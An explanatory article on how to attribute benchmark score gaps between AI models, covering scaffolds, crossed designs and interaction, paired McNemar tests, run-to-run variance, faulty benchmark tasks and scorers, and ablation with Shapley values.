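# Explaining Why One AI Model Outperforms Another on the Same Tasks

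## What it means to explain a gap between two models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The gap between two models is the difference between their scores on the same benchmark. Many differences between the models, or in how they were tested, could produce it. One model may have learned more facts in training, searched the web better during the test, or run inside better software. Explaining the gap means working out how much of it comes from each cause.

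One model's lead over another can disappear when the test conditions change. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast world events more accurately than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when each model did its own research, but less accurately when both worked from the same research summaries. If Opus's lead had come purely from better judgment, it should have survived the switch to shared summaries, so its original score may partly or wholly reflect skill at finding evidence.

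### What a benchmark scores

In this field, a model is usually a large language model, a trained network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 on high effort and GPT-5 on minimal effort are two models. A task is one scored question or job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that a task needs defined inputs and success criteria. It calls each attempt at a task a "trial", since the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

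Some benchmarks consist only of questions, while others require a model to complete a job. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 reported problems from public Python projects, and a model passes a task if its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking other tests. To do this, a model that only produces text needs tools, which are functions it can request by name, such as a web search or a command that runs code. It also needs software to carry out the requests.

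That software is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and retries. Many authors call it the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into six jobs. In a bug repair, for example, the scaffold shows the model the output of the failing test (observation), selects which files go into the prompt (context), controls whether the model gets another attempt (control), runs the edit that the model proposes (action), keeps a record of what the model has already tried (state), and checks the final patch before submitting it (verification). "Harness" can also mean the software that runs a benchmark and grades the answers. Anthropic calls that the evaluation harness, and it is not part of the scaffold.

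Benchmarks score systems, each made up of a model and its scaffold, but readers usually draw conclusions about the model alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that published scores for agents (systems that act over many steps) name the model but mostly leave out the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues computed a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well an observed ranking would hold up under other conditions of the same kind. For whole systems facing new tasks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. For the underlying models, whose ranking should also hold up when the scaffold changes, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore help readers choose a product even when it is a poor guide to which model is stronger.

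Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who ranks models is making a claim about the model, so its effect has to be separated from the scaffold's, even though they grant that nobody deploys a model without a scaffold. Hardy and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms. A good fit between one model and one scaffold is a real advantage for a buyer choosing a system, but it is noise for a researcher ranking models.

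### Attribution as a counterfactual

An attribution is a claim that a specific cause accounts for a specific part of the gap between two models. It is a counterfactual claim about how large the gap would be if the models were equal in that one respect, which may never have been tested.

Suppose model A scores 70% on a set of research questions and model B scores 58%, each doing its own searching. When the testers give both models the same documents, A scores 68% and B scores 64%. The gap has shrunk from 12 points to 4, so the testers may attribute 8 points to information access. If G is the observed gap and G′ is the gap after equalising one cause, the attributed part is G − G′ and the remainder is G′. The attributed part is larger than G if the trailing model takes the lead, and negative if equalising the cause widens the gap.

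Epidemiologists and economists developed this approach to explain gaps between groups of people. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, where 56.4% of white applicants in their data and 43.9% of Black applicants reached panel discussion. They asked how much of the difference would remain if the two groups were equal in factors such as career stage, their institutions' funding, and the reviewers' preliminary scores. Under their assumptions, only equal preliminary scores could close the gap. This result is informative, but it doesn't explain why the preliminary scores differ. An attribution for AI models can be correct but incomplete in the same way. For example, tracing a coding gap to one model's habit of submitting broken patches doesn't explain why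 it submits them.

Describing how two models differ is weaker than explaining why one outperforms the other. Liptay and colleagues built a forecasting agent more accurate than any single model and compared its written rationales with those of Opus 4.6. Asking why a forecast might turn out wrong was among the three most prominent features in 37.8% of the agent's rationales and 9.5% of those from Opus. This may be the reason for the difference in accuracy. But the researchers note that the agent wrote its rationales to a designed structure, and the comparison does not show how much accuracy Opus would gain by adding such passages.

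Correlating scores with features goes wrong more subtly. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, re-examined a finding that the wage gap between Black and white men in the United States shrinks by 72% after controlling for test scores from youth. Family circumstances in childhood affect both test scores and later wages, so some of that 72% might be due to childhood circumstances. With those circumstances in the model, they estimated that equalising test scores alone would remove 66% of the gap, equalising childhood circumstances alone 26%, and equalising both 74%. Separate shares of a gap need not add up to the combined share. Here they add up to 92% because childhood circumstances affect wages partly through test scores, and both separate estimates include that part.

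These estimates are valid only if no unmeasured factor distorts the effect of test scores, which cannot be confirmed from the data. AI researchers have an advantage because they can run the same model again with other documents or in another scaffold, whereas nobody can change an adult's childhood. The advantage is smaller for knowledge, which training fixes before the test begins, so testers mostly have to supply the missing facts from outside.

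### The candidate causes

Six causes account for most of the explanations that researchers offer.

| Cause | What may differ between two models | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts a model can recall from training without looking anything up | One quiz contestant remembers the capital of Burkina Faso and the other does not |
| Information access | What a model can find or receives at test time | Two students sit an open-book exam, and one has brought the better book |
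| Prompt sensitivity | How far the score depends on the wording and layout of the prompt | A cook who works well from recipes in grams makes mistakes with cups |
| Task selection | Which tasks each model attempts | One surgeon has the better survival rate because she takes the easier patients |
| Learning speed | How quickly performance rises with examples or attempts during the test | Two recruits know equally little on Monday, and one does the job well by Wednesday |
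| Scaffold | The software around the model | A carpenter builds a better chair in a full workshop than with a pocketknife |

Two different causes can produce the same score. If one model recalls who won a by-election and another finds the name with a search tool, each earns one point, and the difference doesn't appear in the results file. Switching off the search tool would reveal it. Causes are harder to separate when a task needs both information and reasoning. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) divide the difficulty of a forecasting question into research (getting better information) and judgment (predicting better from the same information), and observe that each can partly substitute for the other. A forecaster who looks up how often earthquakes strike a region has less need of good intuition about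 earthquakes, and one who reasons well about a government's interests may not need to find the minister's statement. A lead could therefore come from either, and a test that equalises only one may understate what the other could have contributed.

### Confounding, crossed designs and interaction

Confounding occurs when two causes vary together in the data, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Here is an invented example, with the percentage of tasks that two models solve in two scaffolds:

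| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 |

If a leaderboard lists only A in the rich scaffold, at 60, and B in the plain one, at 50, A leads by 10 points. Because the models appear in different scaffolds, readers can't tell how much of that lead comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The full table shows B 10 points ahead in the plain scaffold and A 5 points ahead in the rich one.

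Real leaderboards look more like the imaginary one than like the full table. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, counted 111 models across 166 public runs, and 93 of the models appear in only one scaffold. Running more combinations does not solve the problem by itself, because other conditions can vary along with the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings of model and scaffold, but their settings, tools and budgets do not all match, so it does not claim to isolate the effect of any single component.

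The remedy is a crossed design, in which each model runs under several conditions and each condition includes several models. The smallest has two models and two scaffolds, as in the table. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that tasks, tool access and resource limits must match in every cell, or the comparison only replaces one confounder with another.

A crossed design also reveals interaction, which is the extent to which the effect of one part depends on which other part it is combined with. In the table, the rich scaffold adds 20 points to model A and 5 points to model B, and the interaction is the difference between those differences, 15 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a version that works for larger grids, in which they take one cell, subtract the averages of its row and its column, and add back the average of the whole grid. For model A in the rich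 scaffold that gives 60 − 50 − 57.5 + 51.25 = 3.75, meaning that this pairing does 3.75 points better than the general quality of the model and of the scaffold would predict. (In a two-by-two table the result is always a quarter of the difference of differences, up to its sign.)

When model and scaffold interact, there is more than one correct way to attribute the gap. Putting both models in the plain scaffold turns A's 10-point leaderboard lead into a 10-point deficit, which attributes 20 points to the scaffold. Putting both in the rich scaffold leaves A ahead by 5, which attributes only 5 points to the scaffold. Without the interaction, model B would also have gained 20 points from the rich scaffold, reaching 70. It would then lead by 10 in either scaffold, and A's leaderboard lead would divide only one way, into 20 points for the scaffold and minus 10 for the model. When there is an interaction,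 anyone attributing the gap has to state the shared condition under which they compared the models.

Interactions between model and scaffold can be large. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the scaffold epam-ai-run solves 95 more tasks than another, sweagent, when both use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both use Claude 4 Sonnet. The interaction is the difference of 44 tasks, more than chance would plausibly produce. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 of the same tasks, running each pair twice. GPT-5.4 came first in the most minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the fullest. Some of this change in ranking is probably luck, since Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle scaffold was one success in 200 attempts. To account for such luck, *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides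 the variation in scores on medical tasks among model, scaffold, interaction and repeated runs of the same pair.

### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing models, because a model that already solves 90% of tasks has only 10 points left to gain. Many analyses therefore convert success rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and a rate of 73% has log-odds of ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Log-odds of 2 and 3 correspond to success rates of about 88% and 95%.

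An interaction between model and scaffold can appear on one scale and disappear on another. A scaffold that lifts one model from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95% helps the weaker model by 16 percentage points more, but helps both about equally in log-odds. Percentage points suit someone who cares how many extra jobs get done. Log-odds are usually better for a researcher asking whether the scaffold does the same thing for both models, because a model that starts near 100% has little room to gain percentage points. Hardy and colleagues use log-odds because methods that treat pass-or-fail results as if they followed a bell curve mislead badly when scores are close to 0 or 100%.

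### The Brier score and its parts

Forecasting benchmarks need another measure because forecasters give probabilities rather than plain answers. The Brier score is the mean squared error of those probabilities, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

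The score splits into parts. Calibration measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies, and refinement measures whether forecasts tell events that happen from those that do not. Bosse and colleagues sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability and write

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty,

where uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and so is the same for every forecaster on the same questions. For calibration a lower number is better, for refinement a higher one.

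In an invented example, a forecaster answers 100 questions, 30 of which resolve "yes". It gives a probability of 20% on 50 of them, and 5 of those resolve "yes" (10%). It gives 60% on the other 50, and 25 of those resolve "yes" (50%). Each forecast is 0.1 above its group's actual frequency, so calibration is 0.1² = 0.01. The actual frequencies, 10% and 50%, are each 0.2 from the overall rate of 30%, so refinement is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18.

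A forecaster who answered 30% to every question would have perfect calibration, no refinement and a Brier score of 0.21. Liptay and colleagues compare this forecaster to a meteorologist who always gives London's average chance of rain and never looks at a radar. They found a similar case among four agents that did their own research, where the one running Grok 4.20 had the best calibration but the worst Brier score.

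Splitting a score into calibration and refinement can show where a gap lies. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 0.155, where lower is better. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated (0.015 against 0.018), but its refinement was clearly worse (0.067 against 0.076, where higher is better), so GPT-5 gained 0.009 on refinement and lost 0.003 on calibration. These figures don't explain why GPT-5's refinement was better, which could be due to better evidence, wider knowledge or sounder reasoning. Better evidence can be ruled out here, because both models forecast from the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered beforehand.

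## Checking that the gap is real

A score gap doesn't always mean that one model is better, because two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score. Any two models also differ in many ways, so a researcher who looks for the reason one scored higher will usually find a plausible one, even when the gap is due to chance. Grading errors can also create a gap between equal models by rejecting correct answers, or hide a gap between unequal models by accepting wrong ones.

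Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. The tasks are a sample from a larger supply, and another sample might have suited the other model better. A model's behavior also varies between attempts at the same task. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap on exactly these tasks is a fixed quantity that can be established without a statistical test. Testing matters because people take the score as evidence about other tasks of the same kind.

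### The paired comparison

Suppose that models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, with these invented results:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 341 | 39 |
| A fails | 22 | 98 |

A solves 380 tasks and B solves 363, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. Both models solve 341 tasks and both fail 98, so the gap comes entirely from the other 61, which statisticians call discordant. A solves 39 of these and B solves the other 22.

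If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any discordant task, as in the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one, drops the tasks on which the models agree. It then gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. This probability is the p-value. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, with b larger than c, then

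p = 2 × (the sum of C(b + c, k) for k from b to b + c) / 2^(b + c),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

If the models disagree on six tasks and A wins all six, p is 2/64, or about 0.03. If they disagree on five and A wins all five, p is 2/32, or about 0.06. The difference between two models that disagree on fewer than six tasks therefore cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, even on a benchmark with thousands of tasks.

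With 61 discordant tasks, the most even split is 31 to 30, which gives a p of 1. At 38 to 23, p is about 0.07, and at 39 to 22 it is about 0.04. A and B in the table have therefore only just passed the threshold. As a quick approximation, b and c must differ by at least 1.96 × √(b + c), which is 15.3 here. Whole numbers that add up to 61 differ by an odd number, so the smallest sufficient lead is 17.

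An unpaired test, which would treat 380 out of 500 and 363 out of 500 as results from two separate sets of tasks, would give a p-value of about 0.22. It would miss the difference because it counts variation in task difficulty as noise, even though both models faced the same tasks. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five open models, the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one to detect the same gap.

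The size of a lead matters less than how it compares with the number of disagreements, meaning questions that only one of the two models got right. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports results for 13 models on 413 legal questions. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 13 questions, winning 52 of their disagreements and losing 39. Grok 4.3 led GPT-5.4-mini by 11, winning 31 and losing 20. The smaller lead is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference (p = 0.12 against 0.17) because it comes from 51 disagreements rather than 91. Two of the 12 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard differ significantly.

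Ranking models on a leaderboard also involves many comparisons, and about one in twenty tests between equally good models will come out significant by chance. Corrections such as Holm's method therefore require smaller p-values when there are more tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims about their ranking need both paired tests and a correction of this kind.

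### What the SWE-bench leaderboard can separate

Liu and colleagues, in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied the exact test to the systems that teams submitted to SWE-bench between 2023 and 2025. The two leading systems each solve 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both solve the same 378 tasks, and each solves 18 that the other fails.

The ten best systems all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. Those 336 tasks cannot help to rank the ten. Liu and colleagues define the effective size of a benchmark as the number of tasks that remain:

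n_eff(S) = the number of tasks i for which 0 < r(i) < |S|.

Here S is the set of systems compared, |S| is its size, and r(i) is the number of them that solve task i. For the top ten, n_eff is 500 − 285 − 51 = 164, or 33% of the benchmark. For all 134 submissions it is 94%, and for the top two it is 36 tasks, or 7%. Effective size thus depends on the systems compared, and a benchmark that easily separates weak systems from strong ones may do little to separate the strong ones from each other.

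None of the 29 pairs of adjacent systems in the top thirty differs significantly, and the smallest p-value is 0.545. The median pair disagrees on 61 tasks and the median gap is one task, so a typical pair splits those 61 tasks 31 to 30. The leading systems also solve mostly the same tasks. Among the 16 systems that solve at least 370 tasks, the stronger of two systems typically solves 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solves. If each system's successes fell on random tasks, the overlap would be about 77%.

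Dropping the uninformative tasks does not help show that a gap is real. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still divide the top twenty, and the spread between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, no neighbouring pair differed significantly, because the paired test already ignored tasks that both models passed or both failed.

Showing that a small gap is real by adding more tasks of the same kind can take a very large number of them. If two systems disagree on 54 of 500 tasks and split them 28 to 26, the benchmark would need about 52 times as many tasks, some 26,000, for the difference to become significant at the same rates. With a split of about 32 to 22, roughly 900 tasks would be enough.

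The same test does find significant differences between 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs on SWE-bench's larger Test split, which has 2,294 tasks. The 24 systems there score from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks. The test can therefore find gaps when systems differ widely and there are enough tasks, but the leaders on Verified are too close together for the test to rank them with 500 tasks.

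### Running the same system twice

Some of the disagreements between two systems would also appear between two runs of one system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model's choice of words deterministic, did not remove the variation. Rounding in parallel computation can still change a word, and the change then affects everything that follows. In two runs at temperature 0 on one repair, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run failed and the second succeeded.

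This variation complicates any explanation that starts from individual tasks. One of the three models, Devstral 2, solved 76% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 49% every time. On the 27% it solved in some attempts but not all, a single success or failure is partly luck, so a researcher who studies one failed run may be trying to explain a chance event.

The number of runs needed depends on the gap. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, the number needed per system to detect a difference δ, with an 80% chance of success, is about

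n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a 5-point gap takes two runs of each system, a 2-point gap takes nine, and a 1-point gap takes 36.

Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests and ran every chain eight times. GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of the chains on its first attempt and 51.2% on average, so it would have ranked seventh after one attempt and fifth after eight. Its rank is still uncertain after eight attempts, because the models ranked third to seventh are within 3 points of each other and each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

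Leaderboards also contain accidental repeats. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which the same scaffold and model appeared more than once on SWE-bench Verified. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores in these cases were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks, with a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points. For comparison, the scores of the top thirty entries span 44 tasks.

Luck alone probably does not explain that median of 27 tasks. Two runs of an unchanged system with a σ of 1.5 points would differ by about 1.7 points on average, or eight or nine tasks. The repeat submissions were made on different dates, and the scaffolds may have changed between them. In the most extreme case, three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 198, 277 and 314. The median is still a useful floor for judging gaps on the leaderboard, because submissions with the same scaffold and model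 names typically differ by about that much.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two models are equally good. If, out of 500 tasks, 31 are solved only by the first model and 30 only by the second, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.9 points in the second model's favour to 3.3 in the first's. The data are consistent with a tie, but also with a 3-point lead, which many buyers would care about. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to choose beforehand the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Liu and colleagues set no such margin and do not claim equivalence.

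System A may be statistically indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is significantly better than C. Among all 435 pairs in the top thirty on Verified, 194 differ significantly, and 41 still do after Holm's correction. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the thirty into tiers by comparing each system with the leader of the current tier. This gives three tiers, of 8, 12 and 10 systems, or two tiers after the correction. A researcher looking for a gap to explain is more likely to find one between systems far apart in the ranking than between neighbours.

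A significant result on the McNemar test can be unreliable because the test treats tasks as independent. Kotawala examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. After allowing for similarity within subjects, Kotawala estimated that it would take 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Much of the lead came from a few subjects, so a benchmark with a different mix of subjects might have shown a much smaller one.

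### Faulty tasks

Repeated runs and paired tests cannot detect a fault in the grading, because the fault recurs every time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

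If a task's tests require a name that its description doesn't give, the task lowers all the scores without changing the gap when every model fails it, but creates a gap when one model happens to know the name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which version of the software introduced the parameter. A lead gained this way would persist through any number of reruns, but it would be poor evidence of better programming.

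Liu and colleagues doubt that faults in the tasks are the main reason the top systems succeed and fail on the same ones. Before any of these systems existed, engineers estimated how long each repair would take a person. They estimated less than 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all of the top ten systems solve, and for 14% of those that none of them solve. This is good evidence that the unsolved tasks are harder, but it doesn't rule out that they are also faulty.

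The problem extends beyond one benchmark. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. Experts checked 56 of these findings and fully confirmed 73%, so the true share is uncertain. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of models on public leaderboards. OpenAI had advised developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so incomplete that unfinished repairs pass.

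### How a benchmark can hide a gap

Faults can also make very different models look alike. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in rows of totals. It must retry failed requests, fetch every page, and submit the records without the duplicates or totals. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script that used no language model scored 96.8.

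One reason was the scaffold, which retried the requests, turned the pages, cleaned the records and submitted the result, leaving the model to fill in a few blanks. The other was the scorer, which compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent had declared and gave credit for a tidy log, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested the scorer with forged submissions. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory report about them lost 0.398.

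To repair the benchmark, the researchers built a minimal scaffold that leaves all these decisions to the model. They also wrote a new scorer that compares the submission with the correct records using F1. If P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of correct records that the agent submitted, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). It is 1 for a perfect set and 0 if no submitted record is correct. To test both repairs, they had seven models do one task five times in each scaffold and graded every submission with both scorers.

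| Scaffold | Model | New scorer | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Minimal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Minimal | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Minimal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Minimal | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Minimal | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Minimal | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| Minimal | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

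Replacing only the scorer did not change the ranking. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so an accurate scorer gave them all perfect marks for work the scaffold had done.

Replacing the scaffold alone did separate the models, but the original scorer still gave misleading scores. Llama 3.3 70B submitted no correct records and received 0.523. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both submitted perfect records, yet Sonnet scored 0.948 and GPT-5 0.768. That gap of 0.18 reflected differences in paperwork. With both the scaffold and the scorer fixed, the scores follow the quality of the records.

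Testing a scorer with forged submissions is easy, and other benchmarks can pass the test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried altered answers on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its scorer gave 1 to a correct run and 0 to versions with a wrong answer or a corrupted database entry.

The repaired ComtradeBench still doesn't clearly separate some models. Four of the seven tie at 1.000 on this task, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 0.006 apart in a broader test with five tasks and ten runs of each. Scores of 0 can also mislead. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the software handled the paging and wrote the final file, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Its 0 therefore reflects trouble producing the output, which the format a prompt demands can also cause, and is weak evidence of how well it copes with an unreliable service.

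## Ablation and dividing a gap among its causes

When a gap between two systems is too large to be due to chance, researchers can look for its causes by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how the score changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) specifies that everything else must stay fixed. If a researcher removes an agent's memory but also changes the prompt, the token budget or the set of tasks, the change in score no longer measures the memory's contribution.

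To explain a gap between two systems, the researcher starts from the weaker one, replaces its parts one at a time with those of the stronger one, and records the score after each replacement. After the last replacement the two systems are identical, so the changes in score add up to the whole gap.

### Why the order matters

In this invented example, two models run in two scaffolds, and the table gives the percentage of tasks that each combination solves:

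| | B's scaffold | A's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 50 | 54 |
| Model A | 62 | 70 |

Model A scores 70 in its own scaffold, and model B scores 50 in its own, a gap of 20 points. Replacing B's scaffold with A's first raises the score from 50 to 54, and then replacing the model raises it to 70, so in this order the scaffold accounts for 4 points and the model for 16. Replacing the model first raises the score to 62, and then replacing the scaffold raises it to 70, so the model accounts for 12 points and the scaffold for 8.

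The credits differ because the model and the scaffold interact. A's scaffold adds 4 points to model B's score and 8 to model A's, so the interaction is 70 − 62 − 54 + 50 = 4 points. Whichever part the researcher replaces last is credited with those 4 points on top of what it would add alone.

Many ablations avoid choosing an order by changing one part, restoring it, and then changing the next. The separate effects then don't add up to the gap. Adding A's parts to B's system separately gains 4 + 12 = 16 points, which is 4 too few. Removing them from A's system separately loses 8 + 16 = 24 points, which is 4 too many. Real interactions can be much larger than this one. In Bulut's data, the same scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result and GPT-4o one of its worst.

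### Averaging over the orders

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from a branch of game theory concerned with dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a system with n replaceable parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S is a set of parts that the researcher has replaced, v(S) is the score with those parts replaced, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two parts, both fractions are ½. The scaffold's value in the example is ½ × (54 − 50) + ½ × (70 − 62) = 6, and the model's is ½ × (62 − 50) + ½ × (70 − 54) = 14.

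*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this formula combines. The credits add up to the whole gap, parts that contribute equally receive equal credit, a part that never changes the score receives none, and if researchers add the scores from two benchmarks, each part's credit for the total is the sum of its credits on the two. Two researchers who apply the formula to the same scores will therefore always report the same division.

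Shapley values split each interaction equally among the parts involved, which hides the interaction. Suppose that model B had scored 42 in A's scaffold and model A had scored 50 in B's, with the other two scores unchanged. The Shapley values would still be 6 for the scaffold and 14 for the model. But A's scaffold would now lower model B's score by 8 points and raise model A's by 20, and the two models would tie in B's scaffold. Anyone thinking of moving model B into A's scaffold needs to know about the 8-point loss, but the scaffold's Shapley value of 6 would suggest a gain.

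### Shapley values for real agents

Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Who's the MVP?*, 2025) divided gaps between models in this way. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action (carrying out the steps) and reflection (reviewing failures), and each can run on a different model. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four, then replaced it with a second model in every possible combination of modules, from none to all four, which makes 2⁴ = 16 systems for each replacement model.

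On math problems, Llama alone solved 18.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone solved 83.4%. Action accounted for 44 points of that 65-point gap by Shapley value, reasoning for 13, and reflection and planning for about 4 each. On tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal, the same two models were 60 points apart, but reasoning accounted for 46 points and action for 7. Neither better action nor better reasoning alone explains Claude's lead on both kinds of task.

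The credits also depend on the starting model. Yang and colleagues repeated one group of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama and checked whether pairs of tested models kept their order. For reasoning, 92% of pairs did, but for reflection only 58% did, close to the 50% expected by chance, so small differences in credit for reflection mean little.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) applied the method to five parts of the scaffold (planning instructions, tool use, memory, reasoning instructions and reflection) and tested all 32 combinations. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that it lowered the score on average. But an ablation measures the effect of everything removed with a part, and the tool-use part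 includes the procedure for submitting an answer, so some of its value comes from that procedure.

Some parts appeared to help or harm depending on which other parts were present. Reasoning instructions lowered the score by 0.068 when the agent had only tools, and raised it by 0.094 when it also had planning and reflection. These figures come from a single run on 100 questions. Over ten runs, the loss of 0.068 shrank to 0.018, well within what chance could produce. Estimates of interactions are noisier than estimates of simple differences because they combine four scores instead of two. If the errors in the scores are independent and of similar size, measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference takes twice as many runs of each system.

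### Ablation paths

Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A system with 21 replaceable parts has 2²¹ combinations, about 2 million. Fawcett and Hoos (2016) faced this problem in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, which studies programs that solve logic, scheduling and planning problems. Such programs have dozens of settings, and automatic tuning tools change many at once, so developers may not know which changes mattered.

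The method follows one path from the default configuration to the tuned one. In each round, it tries every remaining change separately and keeps the one that gives the best performance. With p changes, this requires testing at most p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 configurations, or 231 for 21 changes.

Automatic tuning changed 21 of the 26 settings of a logic solver called SPEAR. On test problems not used for tuning, its average running time, with a heavy penalty for unsolved problems, fell from 569.6 seconds to 1.3. Changing only the rule for choosing which variable to try next cut the time to 1.8 seconds, achieving 99.9% of the improvement. In all five cases Fawcett and Hoos studied, one to four settings accounted for more than 95% of the gain.

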